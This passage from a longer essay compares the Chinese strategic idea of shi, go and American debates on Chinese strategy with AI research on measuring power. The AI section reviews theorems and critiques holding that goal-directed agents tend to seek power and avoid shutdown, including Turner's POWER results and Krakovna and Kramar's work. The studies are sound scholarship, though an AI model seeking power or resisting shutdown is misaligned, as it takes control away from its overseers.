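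Several recent philosophers of science have moved away from laws. Nancy Cartwright argues that scientific laws are rarely true as they stand, because something nearly always interferes. If a falling stone is magnetic and a magnet is nearby, the stone won't follow the path it would take under gravity alone. Scientists protect the law by adding "other things being equal", but they can't say which things or in what way they must be equal. Cartwright thinks that capacities, such as the earth's capacity to attract the stone, are what really exist. A law holds only where a stable arrangement of capacities keeps producing the same behavior, and she calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine". Cheng thinks this comes very close to shi.

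John Heil has a related view about dispositions, the properties that make a thing behave in a certain way under the right conditions. Salt is soluble even in a world without water, and it stays soluble inside a block of ice. Similarly, a drawn crossbow has real force even if it never shoots. Heil also thinks that the salt and the water produce the dissolving together, at the same time, rather than one event causing the next.

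Cheng then points out that in modern Chinese one can "make shi" (*zao shi*), as campaigners do when they build momentum, but if Heil is right, nobody can make a disposition this way, because dispositions belong to a thing's inner nature. Cheng gives the example of courage, which Western philosophers tend to treat as something inside a person. The ancient Chinese seem to have thought it depended on the surroundings as well. He says that soldiers placed at the edge of a cliff will all be brave. He suspects that the Western assumption comes from religion, since God could hardly condemn people at the Last Judgment for qualities that depended on their surroundings.

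The example is good but not decisive. Heil could reply that the soldiers always had a disposition to fight if trapped, just as salt is always soluble, and that the cliff brought it out. The general would then have created the circumstances but left the disposition unchanged. To refute this, Cheng would need a disposition that itself changes with the surroundings. A key's power to open a certain door looks like one, because a locksmith can remove it by changing the lock without touching the key. An army's power to hold a pass similarly disappears when the enemy finds another road, although the soldiers are no different.

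Cartwright's machines fit shi better than Heil's dispositions do, because a scientist can build one by arranging things that already have capacities. But she defines them by the regular behavior they produce when run repeatedly. In war, such regularity would be a liability because the enemy could study it.

Cheng regards these philosophers as signs that a civilization built on laws is beginning to examine its foundations, and so as support for Jullien. He adds the American advocates of "nudging", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want governments to arrange choices so that people tend to make better ones without necessarily noticing. Nudging does sound like shi, but it seems more natural to conclude from this that the idea was never peculiarly Chinese. Nudging has also raised a worry that Billeter would recognize, about who decides which choices people should be steered toward.

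### If East and West are left out

Chia and Holt (2023), in *Strategy, Intentionality and Success*, apply Jullien's distinction to companies without tying either side of it to a region. In what they call a means-ends logic, managers picture a result, plan how to reach it and consider themselves successful if events match what they pictured. In a "logic of situation", which they take from Jullien, the right response arises from the momentum of events. They treat these as two of several ways any organization might act.

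They also report a common objection, that strategy without prior intentions leaves people passive. This applies to Jullien's general if he only follows tendencies, but Sun Tzu's general also picks the ground, spreads false reports and starves people. A version of the distinction that fits him has to allow for intentions, and probably plans.

Strategists may differ in what they fix beforehand. Some fix the sequence of moves that leads to victory. Others fix some of the conditions and leave the moves open, because they expect to do well in most of the sequences that remain possible. Both kinds of strategist can have the same goal and calculate equally hard.

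A small example shows why a general might prefer to work on conditions. Suppose a campaign has five stages and the enemy can reply in three ways at each, which makes 3⁵, or 243, possible campaigns. A complete plan of the kind Holmes attributes to Clausewitz would need an instruction for each of the 121 positions (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) in which the general might have to move. If he can arrange conditions so that the enemy has only one sensible reply at three of the stages, only 3², or 9, campaigns are left. If he would be content with how all nine end, he doesn't need to predict which one will happen.

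Real enemies have more than three options, and they sometimes don't act sensibly. The example also favors the general who works on conditions, because it assumes he knows what the enemy will find sensible. Still, it gives a reason for his method that doesn't depend on Chinese or European ideas about creation. The number of replies he would have to foresee grows very quickly, so making most of them harmless is often easier.

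Sun Bin both cultivated shi and planned it. His first march on Daliang forced the Wei army to choose between giving up its siege and leaving its own capital exposed, and either choice would help Qi. At Maling he left much of the pursuit to Pang but planned its end, down to the pass, the tree and the hour. This plan was more fragile, because the ten thousand men waiting in ambush would have missed Pang that night if he had camped a few kilometers short of the pass.

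## Go, American strategists and the claim of a Chinese way of war

In its July 2002 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon said that Chinese strategists used a concept, shi, that had no Western equivalent. The report said that Chinese linguists explained shi as "the alignment of forces" or the "propensity of things", although the second phrase is also the English title of Jullien's book. *Learning from the Stones* (Lai 2004), a study for the US Army War College, quoted the passage and suggested that American officers could learn shi by playing the Chinese board game go, or *weiqi*.

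### What a stone is worth

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone or a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The *ko* rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same point forever. A player who has just lost a stone there must play elsewhere before retaking the point, so he usually makes a threat that his opponent has to answer.

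All stones are alike, so a stone's value depends entirely on its position. Territory takes the fewest stones to surround in the corners, where the edges of the board enclose part of it. Surrounding a block of nine points takes six stones in a corner, nine on a side and twelve in the middle.

Stones can also be valuable for the open space they face. A row of Black stones facing an empty center surrounds no territory yet. But if White plays in the center later, those White stones will have to run for safety, and Black can take new territory while chasing them. Chinese players call this outward strength *waishi*, or "outside shi", and contrast it with solid territory.

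In an artificial example, White fills the whole third line from the edge and Black fills the whole fourth line. White uses 56 stones to surround 136 points along the edge, and Black uses 48 to surround 121 points in the middle. Black gets slightly more per stone (about 2.5 points against 2.4). However, White's territory becomes safe bit by bit, while Black has almost none until his ring is nearly closed, and White can ruin Black's territory by breaking in.

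Lai works through a professional game from August 2003. Early on, White secured a corner and Black placed his stones facing outward, which Lai describes as taking territory on one side and creating shi on the other. Black later used the strength he had gained in a fight at the top of the board to make a decisive push into the center, and he won by 3¾ points.

### Boorman's Mao

The idea of explaining Chinese strategy through go was already 35 years old. Scott Boorman, later a sociologist at Yale, wrote *The Protracted Game* at nineteen and published it in 1969. According to Healy (2016), he saw a rigorous parallel between go and the long campaigns of Mao Zedong. Boorman reasoned that if go and Communist strategy came from the same tradition, the game would be a more realistic model of that strategy than anything a Western social scientist might invent.

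Boorman compared the mountains and deserts where Mao built his bases to the corners and edges where a go player begins. He also matched the start of the 1946 Manchurian campaign to an opening pattern from a professional go player's book.

Shotwell (2011), a go player, raises several objections to comparing Mao's campaigns to go in *Thoughts on the Relationship of Go to On China by Henry Kissinger*. Mao did not choose his first bases freely, and he wanted all of China, whereas a go player is content with slightly more than half the board. Mao's Nationalist and Japanese enemies also came from countries that played go. Boorman's Manchurian diagram leaves out White's last move, and his Communists play White in one chapter and Black in another. Boorman had so much freedom in setting up the board that he could probably have found a go position to match almost any campaign.

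Shotwell adds that Mao's many volumes mention go only three times, in very minor ways. This makes Boorman's case look slightly weaker than it is, because Mao compared setting up guerrilla bases to moves that dominate space on a go board in his 1938 lectures on protracted war. He evidently found the comparison useful for explaining his strategy, but that doesn't mean he got the strategy from the game.

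No known evidence connects Sun Tzu with go. Shotwell points out that the early military books never mention the game and that the oldest known board dates from 179 BC. Later writers seem to have applied ideas about war to go. Shotwell (2013), in *Why the West Plays Chess and the East Plays Go*, cites Huan Tan, a scholar who lived around the beginning of the first century AD. Huan thought the best go players spread their stones widely to encircle the opponent, while the worst clung to their own territory. This resembles Sun Tzu's ranking of strategies, in which attacking the enemy's plans comes first and besieging his cities last.

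### Lai's lessons for officers

Lai contrasts go with games that he thinks shape American habits. Chess players fight to destroy an army and trap a king, while go players compete for a relative gain on several fronts at once. His division resembles Jullien's contrast between East and West and has a similar weakness. Lai offers soccer as another model of Sun Tzu's way of war, but soccer is also popular in Britain and Germany, so if a nation's games shaped its strategy this directly, we would expect those countries to fight as Sun Tzu advised.

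Lai also applies go to particular policies. In the 1960s China built sports stadiums in African countries, with no immediate return. African votes then helped it win China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. Lai compares the stadiums to an early stone that threatens nothing but has many possible uses later. During the 1990s, the United States repeatedly threatened to withdraw China's trade privileges over human rights. Lai considers this a badly constructed ko threat, because Washington kept changing its demands and would have hurt itself by carrying out the threat. The analysis is good, but an experienced negotiator could have reached it without knowing go.

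Taiwan is Lai's main case. In the 2003 game, White, played by Zhou Junxun, a professional from Taiwan, ended up with a single stone cut off beside a large Black area, and Lai says that many Chinese see Taiwan the same way. He thinks Beijing was building shi around the island through trade, missiles and better relations with Washington. Trade with the mainland grew from under 1 percent of Taiwan's total in 1983 to over 15 percent in 2002. In December 2003, when Taiwan's president was planning referendums that angered Beijing, President Bush publicly opposed any unilateral change, and Lai writes that China did not have to fire missiles this time.

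This is Lai's best evidence, because another government did what Beijing wanted. But the United States also had its own reasons to avoid a crisis, with its forces busy in Iraq. Lai thought the growing ties suggested that a "virtual unification" was possible within ten years. More than twenty years later, Taiwan still governs itself. His prediction was not strictly wrong, since he said only that unification was possible, but either the position he described was weaker than it looked or Taiwan's voters could resist it more easily than a Go player can resist a wall of stones.

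By 2011 he was nonetheless telling senior officers that go was the key to how the Chinese think, according to American Go E-Journal's *U.S. Strategists Learning from Go, says Wall Street Journal* (2011).

### Kissinger and Pillsbury

Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the American opening to China as national security adviser, brought the comparison to a much wider audience in *On China* (2011). He begins with Mao preparing for war with India in 1962 and drawing a lesson from a conflict about 1,300 years earlier. He later interprets China's wars in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to escape encirclement, like the moves of a go player.

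The anecdote shows that Mao knew his history and expected his generals to know it, but not that the old war decided what he did. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* compares him to American strategists who cite Greece and Rome but seldom propose copying what Pericles did. Kissinger's use of go adds little independent support either. Shotwell notes that Kissinger did not play the game and that his footnotes cite Boorman's book and an article Lai co-wrote.

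Michael Pillsbury, a longtime Pentagon adviser, gave shi a more sinister role in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015). He argues that hawks in Beijing are following a secret plan, based on texts about the Warring States, to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049. In a passage printed by Taiwan News, he says two elements of shi are critical to Chinese strategy: deceiving others into doing your bidding, and waiting for the best moment to strike. Sun Tzu recommends both, but Pillsbury reduces shi to little more than these two elements and leaves out the arrangement that gives a position its force.

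His main historical example is the opening to China. In his account, Mao drew Nixon in by starting border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, testing nuclear weapons near the Soviet border, and sending an invitation through the journalist Edgar Snow in 1970. Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, compares this with the American record:

- Nixon had argued in a 1967 article against leaving China outside "the family of nations" forever.
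- On February 1, 1969, weeks before the first big border clash, he told his staff to encourage the idea that he was exploring a rapprochement.
- Four days later he ordered a review of China policy.
- The nuclear tests took place at Lop Nur, which was China's only test site, so their location signaled nothing.

Mattis grants that China probably exploited American eagerness once talks began. That would be skillful bargaining, but Nixon had already expressed this eagerness, so Mao could not have created it.

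Pillsbury also relies on defectors. Mattis found that one of them had lived in the United States since 1972 and had never been a Chinese official. Another defector told Pillsbury that the hawks admired King Goujian of Yue, who endured years of humiliation before destroying his rival. The Strategy Bridge replies that nearly everyone in China knows this story, much as Westerners know David and Goliath.

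Some specialists were kinder, including Waldron (2015), who called *The Hundred-Year Marathon* popular rather than academic but largely accurate. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston disagreed in a 2019 article in *Survival*, arguing that Pillsbury's sources often fail to support his claims. The critics have the better case on shi, but that does not settle whether Pillsbury's broader warning is right, since China could well want to overtake the United States without having a secret plan from the Warring States period.

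### Force when strong

Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) had already challenged the idea that Chinese strategy is patient and indirect. He studied the seven military classics, including the *Art of War*, and then the policy papers that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) wrote about the Mongols. He found plenty of Confucian language about winning by virtue, but it had little connection with what officials recommended. They treated conflict as normal and preferred attack to defense, and defense to accommodation. The Ming tended to attack when they were strong, and turned to walls, trade and payments as they grew weaker.

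The classics call this adjustment *quanbian*, which Johnston translates as "absolute flexibility". Its first syllable is the same *quan* that Sun Tzu connects with shi. Johnston's finding is strong evidence against the claim that China is peaceful, but it counts less clearly against the claim that China acts on shi. A general who waits for a good position and then strikes would leave a similar record, as would a government that had never heard of Sun Tzu and based its decisions on relative troop numbers.

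Andrew Wilson, a historian at the US Naval War College, doubts that shi is uniquely Chinese. According to reading notes titled *The Seven Military Classics Of Ancient China*, he thinks anyone can understand the concept and compares it to ideas in Caesar and Clausewitz. In *Wei Qi or Won't Xi*, Dickey similarly argues that every leader has to arrange circumstances before using force.

Lepri (2026), a US Army strategist, goes further, arguing that circumstances, not culture, determine strategy. A state in Sun Tzu's time that won a costly battle could fall to a third state, and Mao faced a far stronger Japanese army, so both had reason to avoid a direct clash. Pericles, the Roman general Fabius and George Washington also avoided direct clashes with stronger enemies. When Mao gained the upper hand in 1948, he fought huge decisive battles.

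These cases refute the claim that only the Chinese fight indirectly. They don't prove that culture has no effect, because Lepri picked them to make his point. A fairer test would compare Chinese and Western commanders who faced similar odds, including those whose choices don't fit his theory.

### The word in Chinese military writing today

Modern Chinese officers use shi constantly, often without thinking of Sun Tzu. The ordinary word for a military posture or situation, *taishi* (態勢), ends in the same character, and a "strategic posture" is a *zhanlüe taishi*. Xi Jinping used *taishi* at the Communist Party congress in 2022, when he told the armed forces to shape China's security posture, deter crises and win local wars. *Taishi* also appears in the phrase for situational awareness. *"Shì" (势) as a sociological concept* (2026) observes that shi spread long ago from the military writers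 into daily life. It is a mistake to treat each appearance of the word as a sign of ancient doctrine, just as it would be to read the English word "strategy" as a reference to Athenian generals.

Some uses of *shi* are closer to the old meaning. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, quotes the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, on releasing information early and "creating momentum" to weaken an enemy's morale. The Chinese phrase is probably *zao shi*, "making shi". But Dickey finds that the 2013 and 2015 books of the same title divide strategy into goals, guidance and tactics, a division that would be familiar in Western staff colleges.

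Stevens makes the most ambitious recent case that shi influences China's conduct. He lists several occasions when China moved against a weak or isolated neighbor after shi, in the sense of the balance of forces, had become favorable. For example, it took islands in the Paracels in 1974 as South Vietnam was collapsing, and occupied Mischief Reef in 1994, two years after American forces had left their base in the Philippines. He also describes wars in which China struck hard and then withdrew, such as those against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979.

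The timing of the seizures is suggestive, but a list of seizures can't show how often China passed up equally good opportunities. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it treats China as following the classics whether it keeps the ground or gives it back. Stevens admits that nobody can currently trace a causal link from the texts to the decisions of China's closed leadership.

### What would count as evidence

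Patience is weak evidence of shi because many other motives produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government guided by shi would wait in 90 percent of crises and an ordinary cautious government in 80 percent. Seeing China wait once should then multiply an observer's odds on shi by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. An observer who began at even odds would move to 53 percent, and five separate cases of waiting would bring him to just 64 percent. A private memo recommending delay in order to build shi would be much stronger evidence. If such a memo were ten times as likely under a government guided by shi, it alone would move him from even odds to 91 percent.

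To show that Sun Tzu's ideas shaped a decision, a memo would have to date from before the outcome and show the options the leaders rejected. Johnston had papers of roughly this kind for the Ming. Speeches and textbooks are weaker evidence, because officers may quote Sun Tzu to dignify a decision they made for other reasons.

Even without archives, analysts could help test the claim by writing down predictions beforehand and stating what would prove them wrong. The most useful predictions would concern cases where shi and ordinary caution would lead to different choices. A go player sometimes gives up a safe corner for outward strength. The equivalent would be a government giving up something it could safely keep in return for a better position later.

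China's withdrawal in its 1962 war with India may be an example of shi. After a month of fighting, China gave back most of the disputed land it had just taken, though it kept Aksai Chin, a high plateau farther west. Stevens thinks the aim was to push India into settling the border. But winter was about to close the Himalayan passes behind the Chinese troops, which would have been a good reason to leave regardless of shi. Minutes of the leaders' discussions might show which reason mattered more.

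## How AI research measures power

A go player can see that a stone is well placed without being able to measure how well. Some AI researchers have tried to measure how well placed an agent is, where an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. They did so because of a dispute about how future AI systems will behave.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A program that makes paperclips and a program that proves theorems would both benefit from staying switched on and from having more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argued that agents good enough at planning will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, since it helps with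 their other objectives, and that people could end up permanently disempowered.

Skeptics replied that the idea that AI would seek power projects human ambition onto machines. Neither side could prove much without a definition of "power". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined it and proved that seeking power is optimal for most goals in a certain class of simple worlds.

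### A map with five places

Those worlds are Markov decision processes, which work like board games with one player. For example, a robot starts in the entrance hall of a building. It can go down to the cellar, where it must stay forever, or up to a landing. From the landing it must go to the east room or the west room and stay there forever.

Each place is a state, and each move is an action. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. Every move succeeds in this building, but if the stairs were icy, "up" might lead to the landing nine times in ten and to the cellar the rest of the time. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

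A reward is a number the robot collects for each step it spends in a state. A reward function lists the reward for every state and represents a goal. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

Suppose the rewards are 0.7 in the cellar, 0.1 on the landing, 0.4 in the west room and 0.9 in the east room. With γ = 0.5, going down is worth 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 0.7. Going up and then east is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.125 + …), or 0.5, so the best policy is to go down. With the same building and rewards but γ = 0.9, going down is worth 6.3 and going up and then east is worth about 7.4, so the best policy is to go up.

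### Counting options

The simplest measure of power is the option count, the number of distinct outcomes an agent can still reach. If a robot can end up in three places from the hall, two from the landing and one from the cellar, it has the most power in the hall by this measure.

This count is easy to calculate but can mislead. A door that opens one time in a thousand counts as much as a door that always opens. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the map, since a chalk line across the cellar floor could turn one outcome into two. More options can also have drawbacks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a longer menu takes more time to consider, and that other people can resent someone who has more choices than they do.

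Turner and colleagues count routes as well as destinations. In their theory, an option is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. They ignore any route that could never be the single best one. For example, if the robot could walk freely between the east and west rooms, pacing back and forth would never beat staying in the better room.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which accounts for actions that don't always have the intended result. They based it on channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information a sender can get through a noisy line. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the message sent and the state that follows as the message received.

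*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the agent fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds the measure in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and a number of steps to look ahead.
2. For each sequence of actions, write down the probability of every outcome.
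3. Find the mix of sequences for which the outcome reveals the most about which sequence the agent used.

Empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S|A), where A is the agent's actions, S is the later state, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows what the agent did, and H(S|A) is how uncertain it remains once the actions are known. Subtracting H(S|A) removes the variety that comes from luck.

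If both doors on the landing work, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment over the next step. If it ends up in the wrong room 10 percent of the time, it has about 0.53 bits (1 − 0.47). If it ends up in the wrong room half the time, it still has two options but no empowerment, because its choice makes no difference. When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so four rooms give 2 bits and eight give 3.

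*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* also has a version that counts only the sequences an agent can complete within its initial budget. This seems sensible, since a robot can't use the stairs if its battery is flat.

Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment on two grounds. First, somebody has to choose how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their maps the result changes depending on whether that number is odd or even. Second, empowerment can fail to reflect what happens along the way. They compare two maps in which an agent passes through a middle state to reach a final one. The agent's empowerment is the same in both, even though it can choose the two states independently in only one of them. They concede that measuring the agent's influence over whole routes might fix this.

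Researchers have also used empowerment to shape and assess behavior. In experiments that Turner and colleagues cite, programs became adversaries when they minimized a human player's empowerment and helpful when they maximized it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the measure to agents built on language models and averages it over the states an agent reaches. If rewards are spread uniformly over states, this average sets a lower limit on the agent's average discounted reward, so it could serve as a rough test of ability that doesn't depend on a particular task. But it measures how much influence an agent has, so a high score isn't evidence that the agent is seeking more.

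### POWER

Turner and colleagues write their own measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. POWER is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy collects from state s for a given goal.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
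- E is the average over goals, which the researcher draws from some chosen distribution.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The usual distribution gives every state an independent reward, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the cellar, the robot gets the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2 across draws, so the cellar has a POWER of 1/2. On the landing, the robot can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

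The chance that one random reward is below x is x, so the chance that the rewards of all n lasting outcomes are below x is xⁿ. The largest reward therefore averages 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

| Lasting outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

The second outcome adds 1/6 to POWER, the third adds 1/12, and the tenth adds only 1/110. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit of empowerment but less POWER than the one before, because an agent choosing among ten outcomes with random values can usually find one it values highly.

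POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. POWER in the entrance hall is about 2/3 when γ is close to 0, because only the next step matters and the robot is choosing between the cellar and the landing. It rises toward 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the robot is then choosing among three permanent homes. Alexander Turner's online essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with two roommates who make a deal. One chooses where they eat ice cream today and the other chooses where they live next year, so the first gains POWER in the short term and the second in the long term.

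A choice adds less POWER if its result doesn't last. If a robot can stay in a room but must return from its balcony after one step, it can spend at most half its time on the balcony. For γ close to 1, its POWER in the room is 7/12, or about 0.58, compared with about 0.67 if it could stay in either place.

If an agent looks far ahead, moves it can easily undo hardly change its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the maximum difference is 0.01. A large change in POWER therefore requires a move that is hard to reverse, such as going down to the cellar.

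### What the theorem proves

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Suppose such an agent can end up in either a large or a small set of lasting outcomes. The large set must contain a copy of the small one, meaning that swapping states in pairs would turn every outcome in the small set into an outcome in the large set. The agent's other possible outcomes must not overlap with either set. Under these conditions, ending up in the large set is optimal for most reward functions.

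"Most" here refers to the permutations of a reward function, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. For any reward function, at least as many permutations must favor the large set as favor the small one. In the five-place building, three different rewards can go to the cellar, the east room and the west room in six ways. Four put the highest reward upstairs and two put it in the cellar.

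The proof swaps the paired states' rewards. This gives each reward function that favors the small set its own partner that favors the large set, so at least as many reward functions favor the large set as the small one.

The theorem applies to shutdown if the map represents being switched off as a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore better for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's real scoring.

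*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorem covers most, but not all, reward functions. It also describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. That description is fair only if readers remember the conditions. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they stated that they had not proved that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

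Moving to the state with the most POWER is not always best. In one of the paper's maps, a step north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and a step northeast to 2/3, yet northeast is the better move for two thirds of goals because going north would be a detour. Turner's essay gives the everyday example of driving to the nearest airport, which is a good start to most long journeys, but not for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere.

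The choice of reward distribution also matters. If the only goal considered is to be in the cellar, the cellar has the most POWER in the building. The essay also includes a map that lacks the necessary symmetry, where a lopsided distribution makes a dead end the best choice about 91 percent of the time.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

POWER is calculated for an optimal policy, which always takes the best available action, so it is a strange measure of what a real agent can do. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

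"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests measuring POWER by the best policy the agent knows about. In its example, one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second branch has more POWER for a perfect agent (3/4 versus 2/3), but the first has more for an agent that knows only the easy outcomes (2/3 versus 1/2). The agent can also gain POWER in this sense without moving, by learning more about its environment.

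In their 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. Their theory requires instead that changing an agent's goal, or some other setting, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If one set of outcomes is then much larger than another, the agent will end up in the larger set under most settings. The theory covers agents that make mistakes, but not agents that can't be redirected, such as a robot that goes down to the cellar whatever its goal.

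In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis to goals that an agent learns in training. *The Veto Variable* summarizes their result as showing that an agent that has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This setup is closer to how developers make AI systems, since training rarely singles out one goal, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it competently.

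Turner has since bluntly criticized the original theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to his essay calling it beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He now thinks the essay gives a badly unrealistic picture of reward. Rewards in training make some behavior more likely to recur, but the finished system doesn't necessarily seek reward or work out how to maximize it.

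This reservation does not affect the mathematics, and it applies less to the later work. Turner says in his note that the paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. But the reservation does mean that nobody can find the optimal policy for a company's reward function and assume that the trained system will follow it.

### Does power help with most goals?

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would probably favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency for it to gather resources or protect its own life.

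Gallow illustrates the preference for later choices with a game in which an agent, Sia, can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are thirty prizes and her desires are random, the first has only a one in thirty chance of being her favorite, so she will almost certainly wait.

He then changes the game to Russian roulette. Sia can stop safely or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She will probably play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, even though she would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. An agent that only wanted to survive would stop at once, so a preference for choices can differ greatly from a preference for staying alive. But this result depends on Sia caring about how many rounds she plays as much as about anything else.

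Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. Most goals we know of aren't like that. Someone who likes a world with a hundred paperclips will probably like one with ninety-nine, and money might help bring about either. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow answered critics of his way of assigning probabilities by asking them to propose a better one. The request is reasonable, but it shows how much his conclusions, like POWER, depend on the distribution of desires.

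His finding about preserving desires is also open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power might help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent might therefore pursue power, and that it might pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks Turner and colleagues support at most the first two claims, while the argument for catastrophe needs the third.

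He also objects that the theorem's result depends on how states are counted. In a version of his example adapted to the five-place building, engineers divide the cellar into 98 stalls where the robot can stay. The building now has 100 lasting outcomes, and the best one is in the cellar for 98 percent of permutations. If the theorem is a good guide to behavior, engineers can make an AI system harmless by adding stalls. But if a sensible agent would treat all the stalls as one place, counting states is no longer a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

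A defender of the theorem could count only outcomes that differ in ways that might matter for a real goal. That seems right, but it requires knowing something about real goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

Thorstad's last objection is that permutations don't show how an agent is likely to turn out. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, so most permutations of a kind person's values favor harming her, but nobody would conclude that kind people are only kind by luck. This is a good objection to treating every permutation as equally likely, though it has less force against Krakovna and Kramar's version, which considers only goals that fit the training. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would learn better values, and cites GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But a chatbot's answer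 to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act.

### Why there is no complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He leaves out rewards and discounting and looks at the probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent produce every set of probabilities it could produce from another, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position is better in every direction, almost every such agent will choose it. Staying alive usually counts as an improvement of this kind, because a living agent can do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one.

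Real choices are rarely so clear, since most of them give up one thing to get another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can be complete and still predict what agents with unknown goals will probably choose. His example works with any number of outcomes above two. With ten, it looks like this:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
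- In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, and the other nine have a chance of 1 in 12 each.

An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain, because the second leaves a 1 in 12 risk. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25 percent, compared with 11 percent in the first. Which position gives more power depends on whether the agent mainly needs to avoid the worst outcome or to have a good chance at the best.

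Tarsney thinks the incompleteness matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That chance would tempt almost any agent that maximizes its expected success, unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose too much by trying. He expects the general argument to be much less predictive in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous.

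## Whether good position is the same as many options

Han Xin's recruits fought better because they had fewer options, but he also hid cavalry and lured the enemy out of its camp, so the battle can't show how much having a good position differs from having many options. Cases with made-up numbers are more useful for that. The three below were invented for this comparison and don't come from the Chinese books or the research on AI.

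### Three invented cases

Two generals can each attack a town or a ford. The general on a ridge would succeed nine times in ten against either target, and the general in a valley three times in ten. A failed attack means defeat.

Another general has a river at his back. While the bridge stands, he can withdraw safely or fight. If he fought, he would win only three times in ten, because his men would start drifting back across the bridge. If he burns it, he has to fight, and he would win six times in ten.

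The last general faces an army starving in the snow. He will win nine times in ten whether he attacks or waits.

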